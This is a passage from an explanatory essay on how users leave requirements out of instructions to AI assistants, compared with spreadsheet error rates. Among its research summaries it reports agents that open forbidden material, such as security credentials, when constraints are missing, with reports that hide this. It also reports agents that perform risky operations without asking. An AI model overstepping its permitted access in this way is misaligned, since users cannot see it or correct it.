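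Nobody seems to have repeated the Oxford study with the public and 2026 models yet. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), published in August, still relies on the Oxford result. It argues that most medical tests of chatbots skip the stage where patients put their problem into words. It also cites a test of ChatGPT Health, a newer product, which suggests that what patients choose to pass on still matters. Borderline recommendations were much more likely to change if family or friends had played down the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7, 95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), and most of the changes were towards less urgent care.

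Researchers can't yet replace the public with simulated users. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, it identified a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Its results across the different scenarios were also unrelated to theirs. Tests with simulated users are therefore likely to underestimate how much trouble real users have.

### Why people leave things out

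*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) offers the most influential explanation. Older software limits people to certain buttons and menus, which also show them what is possible. A chatbot accepts anything, so users have to imagine what to ask for and what will come back. The "gulf of envisioning" is the gap between someone's initial idea and a prompt that would get a good result.

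One of their examples is "Write a toast for Taylor". The user may know that Taylor is a close friend who is retiring and plays golf, and that the toast should be funny and last five minutes, but none of this is in the prompt. Leaving it out would be normal in a conversation with someone else who knew Taylor, because that person could supply most of it.

Subramonyam and colleagues divide the gulf into three gaps, any of which could affect the designer's request to "send my accountant every invoice over 500 pounds". She may not know whether the assistant can open a PDF and read the total (the "capability gap"). She may not realise she has to mention tax and credit notes (the "instruction gap"). And she may not have pictured what the accountant will receive, which could be 30 separate emails or one message with 30 attachments (the "intentionality gap").

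This theory is based on research in psychology and design, and the paper doesn't measure how often each gap occurs. But the theory fits several of the results. Google's programmers left out facts about the rest of the code, possibly because they assumed the model already had access to it. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), 16 people asked an assistant for help with software, and some didn't recognise that their wording affected the answer. One thought the assistant worked the "same as a search engine". Only two participants broke the task into steps in their prompts and got the output they wanted.

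Medical patients may also not know which symptoms matter, so doctors ask questions. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one in 66 cases. The study doesn't show what an AI assistant does when it has the chance to ask.

Another possible reason is that people know they are being vague and don't think more detail is worth the effort. Programmers using Google's editing tool saw an instruction in the interface to be specific, but few were, even on their second attempt. Nam and colleagues suggest an "economics of prompting", in which people weigh the work of writing a better prompt against what they expect to gain. Some of the people who wanted help with software called the prompting guidelines "not necessary", because it was quicker to keep trying.

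For a one-off request, it can make sense to try a vague prompt that takes five seconds and works half the time before writing a careful one that takes two minutes. But this doesn't explain why some students made only trivial edits to a prompt that they knew had failed. They seem to have lacked an idea of what to add. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still lists the gulf of envisioning as a core challenge, and calls for interfaces that make it easier to guide a model and for models that understand users better.

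### Instructions that apply to later cases

Nearly all of this evidence is about one-off requests. Nobody seems to have measured how often end users make errors in standing instructions, such as ChatGPT's custom instructions, saved preferences or instructions for assistants they set up themselves. Benchmarks such as *Ask Now, Use Later* include standing rules, but they test assistants rather than the people who instruct them.

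Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues' recipe chatbot study comes closest to a study of standing instructions, because its participants were in effect writing them. Their reluctance to test systematically is therefore more worrying than it would be for a single request.

The rates for one-off requests need adjusting before they are applied to standing instructions. In the Oxford sample, 16 of 30 people started with an incomplete message, but only nine added nothing later. With a standing instruction, there may be no conversation in which to add the missing part, so the higher figure might be the better guide. But people might take more care over an instruction they expect to keep.

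Looking at a few results is unlikely to reveal a rare problem. If the designer's instruction goes wrong only for credit notes, and these make up 2% of the emails it handles, she has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of seeing one among the first ten. She would have to check 35 emails to have an even chance.

A useful study would start with standing instructions that end users have written for their own purposes. Researchers could then show each person new cases, ask what should happen in each, and compare the answers with that person's instructions. Madejski and colleagues did roughly this with Facebook settings. This method would reveal omissions that logs and complaints can't.

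| Evidence | What it counts (denominator) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nam and colleagues, programmers | About 100,000 code-editing requests | 7% repeated the previous prompt exactly |
| Nam and colleagues, programmers | 72 requests chosen because they failed | 93% left something out |
| Zhu and colleagues, chatbot users | 211,414 opening requests | No error rate, but experienced users gave more context |
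| Mysore and colleagues, chatbot users | Writing sessions with at least two user messages | Restating or elaborating was among the follow-ups seen in 18–30% |
| Ojewale and colleagues, students | 194 conversations they chose to submit | 23% failed, and ChatGPT mainly misunderstood the request in 8% |
| Complaints about chatbots | Problems that users reported | 3.6% were task comprehension failures |
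| Nguyen and colleagues, beginners | Eight set problems for each of 120 students | Students struggled to write and improve descriptions |
| Bean and colleagues, UK adults | 30 sampled medical conversations | 53% began with incomplete information, and in 30% the user never added any |
| Standing instructions by end users | – | No measured rate |

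## What does an assistant do with what the user left out?

A spreadsheet formula runs exactly as written, so one that doesn't allow for credit notes mishandles every credit note in the same way. An AI assistant given an incomplete instruction can guess what the user wanted, ask, stop, or carry on without the missing part. The omission may therefore do no harm, or do harm that nobody notices.

Following an instruction word for word is sometimes a mistake. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a test of how assistants handle unstated expectations, gives the example of a user at a medical appointment who says "Turn on Do Not Disturb". Completely silencing the phone obeys the instruction, but the user may still expect emergency contacts to get through.

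*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts assistants' responses to vague research questions into three types. The assistant asks a question, states an assumption and goes ahead, or answers as if nothing were missing, which is the only response that hides the gap from the user.

### Guessing what the user wanted

Models often meet requirements that nobody stated. In the experiment with 20 requirements per task, Yang and colleagues counted an unstated requirement as guessed if at least 98% of a model's outputs met it. By this standard, the models guessed right in 41.1% of cases.

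They did much better on format (70.7%), such as putting a summary at the top, than on conditional requirements (22.9%), which apply only to some inputs. Many users want a summary, so companies have probably trained their models to provide one. The designer's assistant will probably lay out its emails well without being told, but it is much less likely to guess what she wants done with a refund, because a rule about credit notes is conditional.

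An assistant is also less likely to keep meeting a requirement it guessed correctly than one it was told. When Yang and colleagues switched between versions of a model, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made its output 48% less likely to be easy to skim. Results on unstated requirements also varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as results on stated ones. Updates hardly matter for a one-off request, but one could stop a standing instruction from working even if its wording hasn't changed.

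An assistant that sometimes guesses right also makes the gap harder to find. The designer needed to check 35 emails for a 50% chance of seeing a mishandled credit note. If the assistant handles half of the credit notes correctly, she needs to check 69 emails for the same chance, or 299 for the 95% chance that Yang and colleagues treat as reliable.

The models in this experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably guess better. But no model can reliably guess a preference that differs from person to person, such as whether an accountant wants credit notes.

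### Finished work that breaks an unstated rule

The effect of a gap depends heavily on what is missing. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested this with agents, which are assistants that carry out a task in several steps using tools. They took 48 tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or compiling a sales report, and wrote seven versions of each. One version contained everything the agent needed. The other six made one kind of information either ambiguous or missing:

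- the goal, meaning the result the user wants
- the context, such as which files or data to use
- the constraints, meaning what the agent may open or change and what needs approval

Huang and colleagues ran five models in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its instructions and tools), with 20,160 runs in total. They checked separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it followed the constraints in the full version, including any that its own instruction left out.

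| Gap in the instruction | Completed | Complied | Did both | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
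| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, a gap in the goal reduced completion by 57.2 percentage points. A gap in the constraints reduced completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0. When the constraints were missing, agents completed slightly more tasks than with full instructions, and every completed run broke the rules.

Part of the 57.2-point loss came from agents that sensibly asked about the goal and waited, then failed to complete the task because nobody answered. Huang and colleagues estimate that answers would have recovered about 15 of those points, assuming the agents then did as well as they did with full instructions, so most of the loss would remain.

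A user who leaves out a goal can usually tell, because the report she gets isn't the one she wanted, or she gets none. If she leaves out a constraint, she gets the report she asked for and has no reason to look further. In one task, the model DeepSeek V4 Pro summarised a website's access logs 12 times, in two harnesses, with either full or ambiguous constraints. Five runs broke the access rules, for example by opening secret security material, but all 12 reports were byte-for-byte identical.

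The designer might not want her assistant to open her bank statements, but she hasn't told it that. If it opens them to check an amount, the accountant still receives the right invoice, and neither she nor the accountant can tell from the email that the assistant opened the statements.

The 73.0 points probably overstate the effect of forgetting a constraint, because the researchers also changed other wording. In the full version of the meeting task, the agent must not open a "validation packet", and the tool's description warns that it exposes protected credentials. The version with missing constraints drops both the ban and the warning. It also tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", so an agent that opens the packet is arguably following its instructions.

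The 98.7% compliance with full instructions is more encouraging because it suggests that agents nearly always follow such rules when someone states them. Neither figure is much evidence about tax or credit notes, because those determine which invoices the designer wants sent, not what the assistant may do.

### Asking instead of guessing

Agents in *AM-Bench* asked a question in 31.8% of runs with a missing goal but only 4.9% of runs with missing constraints. A missing constraint, unlike a missing goal, doesn't prevent an agent from finishing the task.

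*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in software operations, such as deleting old files or restarting a service. Agents asked more often when it was less clear which object the user meant. But they acted almost as often when a mistake would damage shared systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). Ji and colleagues suggest that finding several matching objects gives an agent an obvious question to ask, whereas danger alone doesn't point to a missing fact. The designer's assistant might therefore ask which of two accountants she means, but not whether it may send a confidential attachment.

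Models also answer simple factual questions that lack the information needed to answer them. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models (which anyone can download) 142 questions, each in full and with its subject removed. "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification, or sometimes declined to answer, on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest.

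Correct answers fell from 59.9% of all questions to 31.8%, while wrong answers fell only slightly, from 38.5% to 34.5%. Among the questions the models answered, the share of wrong answers rose from 39.1% to 52.0%, so the total stayed nearly level only because they answered fewer questions. It therefore doesn't show that the models asked whenever they would otherwise have gone wrong.

Only 5.7% of answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing, so the wording gave little warning that an answer was a guess. The researchers had told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged questions and caveats. A chatbot with other instructions might ask more often.

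Each question an assistant asks interrupts the user, so asking more isn't always better. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off in *LHAW*, using long tasks in office work, coding and online tool use. They removed one or two pieces of information from each instruction and let agents question a simulated user who knew the answers.

On the tool tasks, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 97% of attempts and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% and Gemini 3 Flash never did. A language model reviewed the attempts that contained questions. It judged that GPT-5.2 had asked unnecessarily in 38% of its attempts and that Gemini 3 Flash had asked too little in 31%.

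Letting the assistant ask questions helped a lot but didn't fully make up for the missing information. Claude Opus 4.5 completed all 100 tool tasks with full instructions, counting a task as completed if at least one of three attempts succeeded. With information removed, it completed 47, or 78 when it could ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked more questions but completed only 74.

Pu and colleagues also told Claude Sonnet 4.5 different things about how busy the user was. When told nothing about this, it asked 186 questions over 300 attempts, and asking raised its average score by 23.3 points. When told that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions, but the gain rose only to 25.6 points. When told that the user was very busy, it asked 124 questions, and the gain fell to 16.7 points.

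### Vague wording and complete-looking instructions

Vague wording can be worse than leaving a detail out. Pu and colleagues found that a phrase like "the file" often led agents to make a confident but wrong assumption. When the detail was missing altogether, agents were sometimes more likely to notice and ask.

In *AM-Bench*, agents did worse with missing information than with ambiguous information, which seems to contradict this, but they never got answers to their questions. They asked about missing goals more than twice as often as ambiguous ones, and Huang and colleagues estimate that with answers they would have succeeded more often on the missing goals (36.6%) than on the ambiguous ones (31.6%). So a user who is available to answer may do better leaving a detail out than hinting at it. For the designer, "send my accountant the large invoices" could be riskier than an instruction that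 obviously lacks a threshold.

An instruction can also look complete when something is missing. Pu and colleagues excluded such cases from their test, such as "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" shortened to "Find me all users". If the designer forgets her threshold and types "send my accountant every invoice", the assistant has no reason to ask and will send them all. *LHAW* therefore does not test some of the omissions least likely to prompt a question.

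These tests mostly remove information artificially, so they measure the effect of a gap, not how often people leave one. The researchers also chose which gaps to include. In half of the 100 tool tasks in *LHAW*, agents had failed every earlier trial that lacked the missing information, so the fall from 100 to 47 partly reflects that choice.

To estimate how often instructions go wrong in practice, we would multiply the share that contain a gap by the share of those gaps that the assistant mishandles. If half of all instructions had a gap and assistants mishandled 40% of them (both invented figures), 20% of instructions would go wrong. The tests only help estimate the share of gaps mishandled, and they use gaps that users might not leave.

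### Adding the missing part later

Someone who notices a gap can fill it in a later message, but this seems to work less well than including everything at the start. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) split complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one per message. In one maths problem, the user first asks how much profit a friend made on a house, then gives the purchase price, the cost of repairs and the rise in value. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average than when the models received the whole instruction in one message.

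Rewording the instructions caused little of this loss, since the models kept 95.1% of their original performance when they received all the pieces in a single message. When the pieces came over several messages, the models tended to answer too early, fill in missing facts with assumptions, and then rely on those early replies, so an invented detail could carry through to the final answer. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that deleting a model's earlier replies partly restored its performance on maths problems, which supports this explanation.

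Laban and colleagues tested models from early 2025 or before. All the tasks could be scored against a set standard, so the loss may differ for something like a wedding speech. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) still found a widespread loss in systems that look up documents before answering. Repeating the earlier information nearly removed the loss with some of the search methods tested.

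Laban and colleagues advise users to start a new conversation and put everything into one message. If the designer has already added "I meant including tax" and "not credit notes" in separate messages, she should probably write out the whole instruction again. An omission can therefore still make the result worse even when the user notices it and supplies the missing fact, as some people in the Oxford medical experiment did.

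### Saying more at the start

Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, tested whether people get better results by spelling out their requirements first. They asked 72 people to write a short program with ChatGPT-4o, such as one that suggests meeting times. Everyone working on the same program got the same brief description, which left many details open.

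One group started straight away. Another first filled in a simple template with headings such as goal, inputs, constraints and assumptions. The remaining group filled in a template that also covered what must always be true, what the program must never do, what unusual cases could arise, and which of several valid results to prefer. The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests on each program.

| Preparation | Average number of failed tests, of 33 |
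|---|---|
| None | 21.5 |
| Simple template | 19.7 |
| Detailed template | 11.4 |

A heading that just said "constraints" helped very little, while the more specific questions seem to have made people think of rules they would otherwise have left to the model. The hidden tests covered rules that the researchers considered plausible, some of which weren't in the description. The detailed template may therefore have helped people decide what they wanted as well as say it.

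The difference between the groups was large and statistically significant in a simple comparison. When the analysis adjusted for the task, the detailed template still roughly halved the expected failures, but this result was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The participants had taken a course on writing software requirements, so end users might fill in the same template less well. Even with the detailed template, only one of 24 people wrote a program that passed every test.

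People who wrote no specification overestimated their program's score by about 23 percentage points, while those with the detailed template underestimated theirs by about 22. The two groups were about equally far off, though Onagh and Nayebi describe the template group as better calibrated. Underestimating is probably the safer error, since it gives people a reason to check.

Yang and colleagues found that adding requirements to a prompt could also lower performance by 19%, because the models struggled to follow them all. The models met 65.2% of the requirements in existing developers' prompts without being told to. It therefore makes sense to leave out what a model does anyway and use the space for exceptions and prohibitions.

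The designer could write: "Send my accountant every invoice I receive for more than 500 pounds including tax. Leave out credit notes and duplicates. Ask me about invoices in other currencies. Don't open anything except my invoice emails and their attachments." The last sentence may be the most important, because agents rarely ask about missing constraints and she couldn't tell from the accountant's emails whether the assistant had opened anything else.

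## Do the older error rates predict errors in instructions to AI?

We can't use the error rate for spreadsheets to estimate how often instructions to AI assistants go wrong. Some of the patterns behind spreadsheet errors, especially omissions and weak checking, also seem to occur in instructions. Nobody seems to have tested whether the people who make the most errors in spreadsheets or rules also make the most in instructions.

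The older error rates could predict errors in instructions to AI in three ways. The rate could be the same, so that someone who gets 4% of cells wrong would misstate about 4% of what they want from an assistant. The pattern could be the same even if the rates differ, with people making the same kinds of mistakes, and more of them as tasks grow. Or the same people could make the most errors in both, so that a manager could expect the staff with the worst spreadsheets to write the worst instructions. Any one of these can be true without the others. For example, everyone might make five times as many errors in instructions as in spreadsheets, while the person who makes the fewest in one still makes the fewest in the other.

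### A human error rate that stays the same

The best case for reusing the old number comes from Panko. In the 1980s, he writes, there was "a kind of Grand Unification in human error research", when researchers in different fields found nearly identical error rates for tasks of similar complexity. Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, compares writing with building spreadsheets at three levels:

| Level | Writing | Spreadsheets | Share people get right |
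|---|---|---|---|
| A single action | Typing or spelling | Typing or pointing to a cell | 99.5% to 99.8% |
| A complete thought | A sentence | A formula | 95% to 98% |
| The whole product | A document | A spreadsheet module | 0%, because any long one contains an error |

An instruction to an assistant consists of sentences, so by this account people should get 2% to 5% of those sentences wrong. Panko writes that if studies of spreadsheets had found different error rates, "the spreadsheet research would certainly be wrong". He attributes most errors to the limits of human memory and thought and hardly any to spreadsheet software, and those limits should be the same when people use a chatbot instead of Excel.

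Error rates in different fields do agree, but less closely than "nearly identical" suggests. Panko gives a usual range of 1% to 5%, which means a 10% to 40% chance of at least one error in ten independent steps. The claim also depends heavily on the tasks being of "similar complexity". *Exploring Human Factors in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) gives typical error rates of 0.5% to 2.4% of words for spelling and around 5% for programming, and suggests that the rate rises with difficulty. Without a way to measure difficulty in advance, anyone can explain away a rate that doesn't fit by saying the task was harder or easier than it looked.

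Error rates also depend on stress and experience. Panko reproduces a table by Swain and Guttman in which moderately high stress multiplies the normal error rate by five for skilled people and by ten for novices, on tasks that require diagnosis and decisions. A normal rate of 2% could therefore become 20% for a novice under this stress, even if the task stayed the same.

The same people can have very different error rates on two spreadsheets. In *The Wall and The Ball*, Irons (2008) gave 11 people Panko's wall task and a harder costing problem about gas-filled balloons, which required the volume of a sphere and Boyle's law. Their cell error rate was 1.67% on the wall task and 11.86% on the harder one. Only seven people handed in the harder spreadsheet, and the difference was not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence against the idea that a person has the same error rate on every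 task.

Reusing the number raises two bigger objections. First, a cell and a requirement are different units. The designer's FILTER formula specifies which invoices to check, which column holds the amount and what the threshold is, so one cell can contain several requirements. A requirement can also take many cells. Second, Panko's rate for writing covers errors in the grammar and meaning of sentences that people wrote, but the designer's main problem is the sentence about credit notes that she didn't write.

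The other objection is that an assistant, unlike Excel, may repair a bad instruction or misread a good one.

### Adding the assistant to the formula

The earlier formula for spreadsheets needs only one change to allow for this. Suppose an instruction should cover *n* requirements. For each one, *q* is the chance that the user leaves it out or misstates it, and *g* is the chance that the assistant then supplies the right reading anyway. A requirement goes wrong only if the user gets it wrong and the assistant doesn't make up for it, which has a chance of *q*(1 − *g*). If the requirements are independent, the chance that at least one goes wrong is:

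1 − (1 − *q*(1 − *g*))ⁿ

Excel never guesses, so *g* is zero for a spreadsheet and the formula turns back into the old one. Here are some results for ten requirements:

| | *q* | *g* | Chance that at least one goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The spreadsheet rate, with no guessing | 4% | 0% | 34% |
| Many omissions, with an excellent guesser | 30% | 95% | 14% |
| Many omissions, with a mediocre guesser | 30% | 41% | 86% |

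The 4% is the laboratory cell error rate of 3.9%, rounded up, and the 41% is how often models met unstated requirements in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. The 30% and 95% are invented. Someone who gets 30% of requirements wrong makes more than seven times as many mistakes as the spreadsheet builder. Yet depending on the assistant, her chance of a bad result could be less than half the spreadsheet builder's or more than twice as high. The spreadsheet error rate alone therefore can't predict how often instructions to an AI lead to bad results.

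The 86% is too high for most one-off requests, because the 41% counts only requirements that a model met almost every time. A requirement that a model meets half the time isn't counted, but it would be met for half of the people who ask once. The 86% is a better guide to standing instructions, which have to work nearly every time.

The formula also uses a single value of *g*, although models guess some kinds of requirement much better than others. With the guess rates Yang and colleagues found for each kind, the same 30% mistake rate gives a 60% chance of a bad result if all ten requirements concern format, and a 93% chance if all ten are conditional.

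A third simplification is that the assistant always follows correctly stated requirements. If it failed on 2% of them, the 14% in the table would rise to about 25%. The assistant, not the user, would have caused part of that 25%, which is one more reason not to compare the figure directly with a spreadsheet error rate.

### How often people miss a requirement

*What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (2024) offers some evidence about *q*. In its study, 30 people with little or no background in language technology looked at existing applications and wrote prompts to reproduce them, including a travel advice chatbot and a customised game of noughts and crosses. Experts had listed each application's requirements in advance.

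Each participant's score was the average of the percentage of requirements that the prompt described correctly and the percentage of features that worked when GPT-4o followed the prompt. Before any training, the two groups scored 21.9% and 24.8%. Even if none of the features had worked, the share of requirements described correctly would be at most double these scores, or 43.8% and 49.6%. So on average, participants missed or misstated more than half of the requirements, a rate over 12 times the cell error rate.

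This is far from 4%, but the tasks were much harder in one respect. Spreadsheet experiments normally give people a written description, whereas these participants had to work out the requirements from a few sample chats or by playing the game. The researchers had also picked applications with requirements that a model would be unlikely to meet by default. An end user who knows exactly what she wants might do much better, or she might do worse because nobody has prepared examples that could remind her of credit notes.

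The study also shows why *g* is hard to estimate. For the game Connect Four, GPT-4o sometimes wrote a text-only version and sometimes a graphical one. The text-only version always announced whose turn it was, even if the participant hadn't asked for it. Six participants who got the graphical version had correctly asked for the announcement, but only one of them got it. Participants who asked for visual features, such as highlighting the column under the mouse, often got the graphical version. Stating one requirement correctly could therefore make the model fail at another, which the formula above doesn't account for.

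### The same people writing rules and prompts

A fairer comparison would have the same people express the same wishes in both forms. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues made this comparison with filters for YouTube comments in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024). Their 37 participants were mostly undergraduates at two US universities, and none had programming experience.

The participants imagined that their own videos about gun control had gone viral. Each of them first labelled 100 real comments "Keep" or "Remove", so the researchers had a record of what each person wanted. This mattered because on half of the comments, no more than 75% of people agreed on the label.

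They then built a filter in each of three ways, in random order:

- **Labelling examples:** they marked more comments, and a conventional machine-learning program learned from the marks.
- **Writing rules:** they listed words, and the filter removed comments containing them. A rule could require words from two lists and make exceptions for a third. The software suggested similar phrases and could catch variant spellings.
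- **Prompting:** they described the unwanted comments in ordinary language, with examples if they liked, and a model decided which comments fitted. The model was gpt-4-1106-preview, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023.

People had 15 minutes for each, not counting time waiting for the computer. Wang and colleagues saved each filter every 30 seconds and tested it on that person's 100 labelled comments.

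They used four measures. Accuracy is the share of all 100 decisions that were right. Precision is the share of removed comments that the person wanted removed, and recall is the share of unwanted comments that the filter removed. A filter that removes only a single unwanted comment has perfect precision but very low recall, while one that removes everything has perfect recall but poor precision. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.

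The table shows how far prompts were ahead of rules, on a scale from 0 to 1. A minus sign means rules did better.

| Prompts compared with rules | After 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | +0.277 | +0.270 | +0.232 |
| F1 | +0.155 | +0.133 | +0.105 |
| Precision | +0.031 | −0.016 | −0.023 |
| Accuracy | +0.021 | +0.011 | +0.001 |

Only the differences in recall and F1 were statistically significant. Prompts also beat labelling on both measures, by 0.205 and 0.141 at the end.

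It may seem odd that prompts could be so far ahead on F1 and no better on accuracy. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose someone wants to remove 35 of the 100 comments, which was the average in the study:

| | Her rule | Her prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted comments removed, of 35 | 14 | 22 |
| Other comments removed by mistake, of 65 | 10 | 18 |
| Precision | 58% | 55% |
| Recall | 40% | 63% |
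| F1 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy | 69% | 69% |

Her prompt catches eight more unwanted comments but also removes eight more that she wanted to keep, so both filters make 31 wrong decisions. The differences between her two filters are close to the real differences. Prompts were better for participants who mainly wanted to avoid abuse, but not for those who worried about silencing people. One participant said that missing unwanted content was "far worse" than losing an extra post, while another wanted to see even frustrating views, to avoid an echo chamber.

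Judged only by the number of wrong decisions, people did about equally well with rules and prompts, though the true difference in accuracy could be up to about four comments in 100 either way. This is the closest we have to evidence that an error rate from an older form also applies to instructions for a model, but I wouldn't read much into the match.

The two kinds of filter went wrong for different reasons, and some of their mistakes weren't misspecification. One participant wanted to remove personal attacks on organisations, but the rule system couldn't distinguish these from comments that contained a word for an attack and a word for an organisation without attacking the organisation. One participant using prompts couldn't work out why the filter had removed "Jessica is the best". Another pasted in a comment as an example of what to remove, and the filter still let it through. The study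 measures the person, the form and the software together, so it can't provide separate values for *q* and *g*.

The gains from prompting also levelled off early, with people reaching on average 95% of their best F1 within five minutes and 95% of their best recall within seven. Rules started lower, but their recall kept rising for the full 15 minutes, and the prompts' lead on F1 shrank by about a third between the fifth minute and the last. The test was too short to show whether rules would eventually have caught up. The early lead may matter less for a filter that someone maintains for months.

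The model is now three years old, and the researchers didn't get its best performance even then. They sent it ten comments at a time to keep waiting times short, after a more careful method had often taken over five minutes. A newer model would probably do better with the same prompts, but the finished keyword rules would remove exactly the same comments today.

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with a 2026 model. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) followed it up by comparing automatic and user-guided ways of improving a prompt. All 16 participants preferred to guide the process, and the resulting filters performed about equally well, but the study didn't compare them with hand-written rules. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (2026) describes a usability study in which people set up trigger-action rules, some of them by talking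 to an assistant. The researchers supplied the tasks, so participants didn't have to decide what they wanted, which is where many omissions begin.

### Which mistakes carry over

People clearly leave things out of instructions to AI too, and omissions may make up a larger share of the errors there. In the study of prompts for existing applications, the 15 people who later received special training averaged 5.6 omissions and 0.5 wrong or ambiguous statements each before it. Omissions were about 92% of their errors, compared with 31% and 53% in Panko's two spreadsheet experiments. One likely reason is that writing a formula requires people to specify more. Typing mistakes should matter less, since a model can usually interpret a misspelt word, although it may not detect that someone typed 5,000 instead of 500.

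The omissions also seem to have done more harm than the wrong statements. Participants who left out more requirements tended to get worse applications (a correlation of −0.49), while the number of wrong statements was almost uncorrelated with quality (0.05). *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* suggests that this is because models can correct some inaccuracies. That may be right, but there was only one wrong statement for every two participants, so an effect would have been hard to detect.

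If most of the errors are omissions, people will probably struggle to find them. Panko puts the detection rate at 85% to 99% for slips, 40% to 60% for faulty formulas, and roughly zero for omissions and other mistakes in the overall plan. Anderson's experiment suggests that roughly zero is too low as a general rule, so the ranking of the three error types is more believable than the exact figures.

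Larger tasks should also produce more errors in both forms, because they offer more chances to make one. Yang and colleagues found that models have trouble with long lists of requirements, so the risk with instructions may grow faster than the formula predicts. Adding a forgotten requirement therefore fixes one problem but slightly increases the chance of others.

The evidence on overconfidence is more mixed. *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* reports a trial in which 27 engineering students had a lesson on reading code instead of one on prompting. Their scores on a prompting test rose by 1.1 percentage points, but their confidence in their prompting rose by 21.9. This resembles Panko's finding that people become more confident as they work, whether or not they improve.

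However, these students may have been underconfident to begin with. They rated their confidence at 2.6 out of 10 before the lesson, when they could already solve about 45% of the problems. Onagh and Nayebi's experiment is better evidence of overconfidence, because people who wrote no specification overestimated their program's score.

Weak checking carries over more clearly to AI instructions. In the study of existing applications, 15 people had the chance to run a prompt in ChatGPT and improve it after a standard prompting tutorial and some practice. Five changed nothing, eight changed only wording or grammar, and two changed a requirement. Another 15 people had practised finding missing and inaccurate requirements, and eight of them made meaningful changes. So people can learn to check better, but ordinary practice with a chatbot helped little.

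Participants in the comment study also checked fewer comments when they wrote prompts, an average of 53 compared with 127 when they wrote rules. This was partly an advantage, since they built a filter with higher recall while reading less abuse. But they found it more tiring to make existing categories of unwanted comment more precise than to add new ones, and they tended to add new ones. Panko describes a similar preference for easy checks among spreadsheet users, who often just look over the results to see whether they seem reasonable, a method he considers popular but ineffective.

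### Whether the same people go wrong

The comment study could have shown whether people who write poor rules also write poor prompts, because all 37 participants did both. Wang and colleagues report the average differences between the systems, but not whether participants' results with rules correlated with their results with prompts.

Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret. The same 100 labels served as the answer key for all three filters, so someone who labelled comments inconsistently would score badly on every filter, however well they wrote it. A sample of 37 people is also small. It would have a good chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.45 or more, but could easily miss a weaker one.

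Success on one spreadsheet task doesn't reliably predict success even on another. In Irons's study, nine of the 11 people got the wall task right, but only one of those nine also got the balloon task right. One of the two who got the wall task wrong had rushed through it to reach the more interesting balloon task, and got that one right. These figures count the four people who never handed in the balloon task as getting it wrong. With so few people, the result mainly shows that a single task is a poor measure of how careful someone is.

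There is better evidence that programming experience helps with prompting. In the trial of the prompting lesson, 55 students described what a program should do, working from examples of its inputs and outputs. Students solved 0.56 more of the eight problems (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 1.04), or about seven percentage points more, for each additional standard deviation of programming experience. Some skill may carry over from code to prompts, such as remembering to specify what happens with an empty list. But the students reported their own experience, and having experience isn't the same as making few errors. More experienced students may also have been better at spotting patterns in the examples.

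*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) gives a reason to expect the older error rates to only partly predict errors in instructions to AI. Among 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without an AI model, the ability to work with the model was distinct from the ability to solve problems alone. People who were better at inferring what others know and adapting to it did better with the model, but not when working alone. The strongest problem-solvers still did best overall, although weaker ones gained most from the help.

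The finding fits the designer's situation, although the study didn't look at spreadsheets or misspecification. To write a good instruction, she has to realise that the assistant hasn't been told how her accountant treats refunds. Writing a formula takes less of that skill, because nobody expects Excel to have such information. Errors in her spreadsheets might therefore modestly predict errors in her instructions, but nobody has measured how well.

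A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could ask a few hundred end users to build several small spreadsheets and write several standing instructions, then compare each person's error rates on the two kinds of task. With only one task of each kind, a participant who happened to rush one would look careless in general.

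## Where is an assistant's behaviour harder to inspect than a formula?

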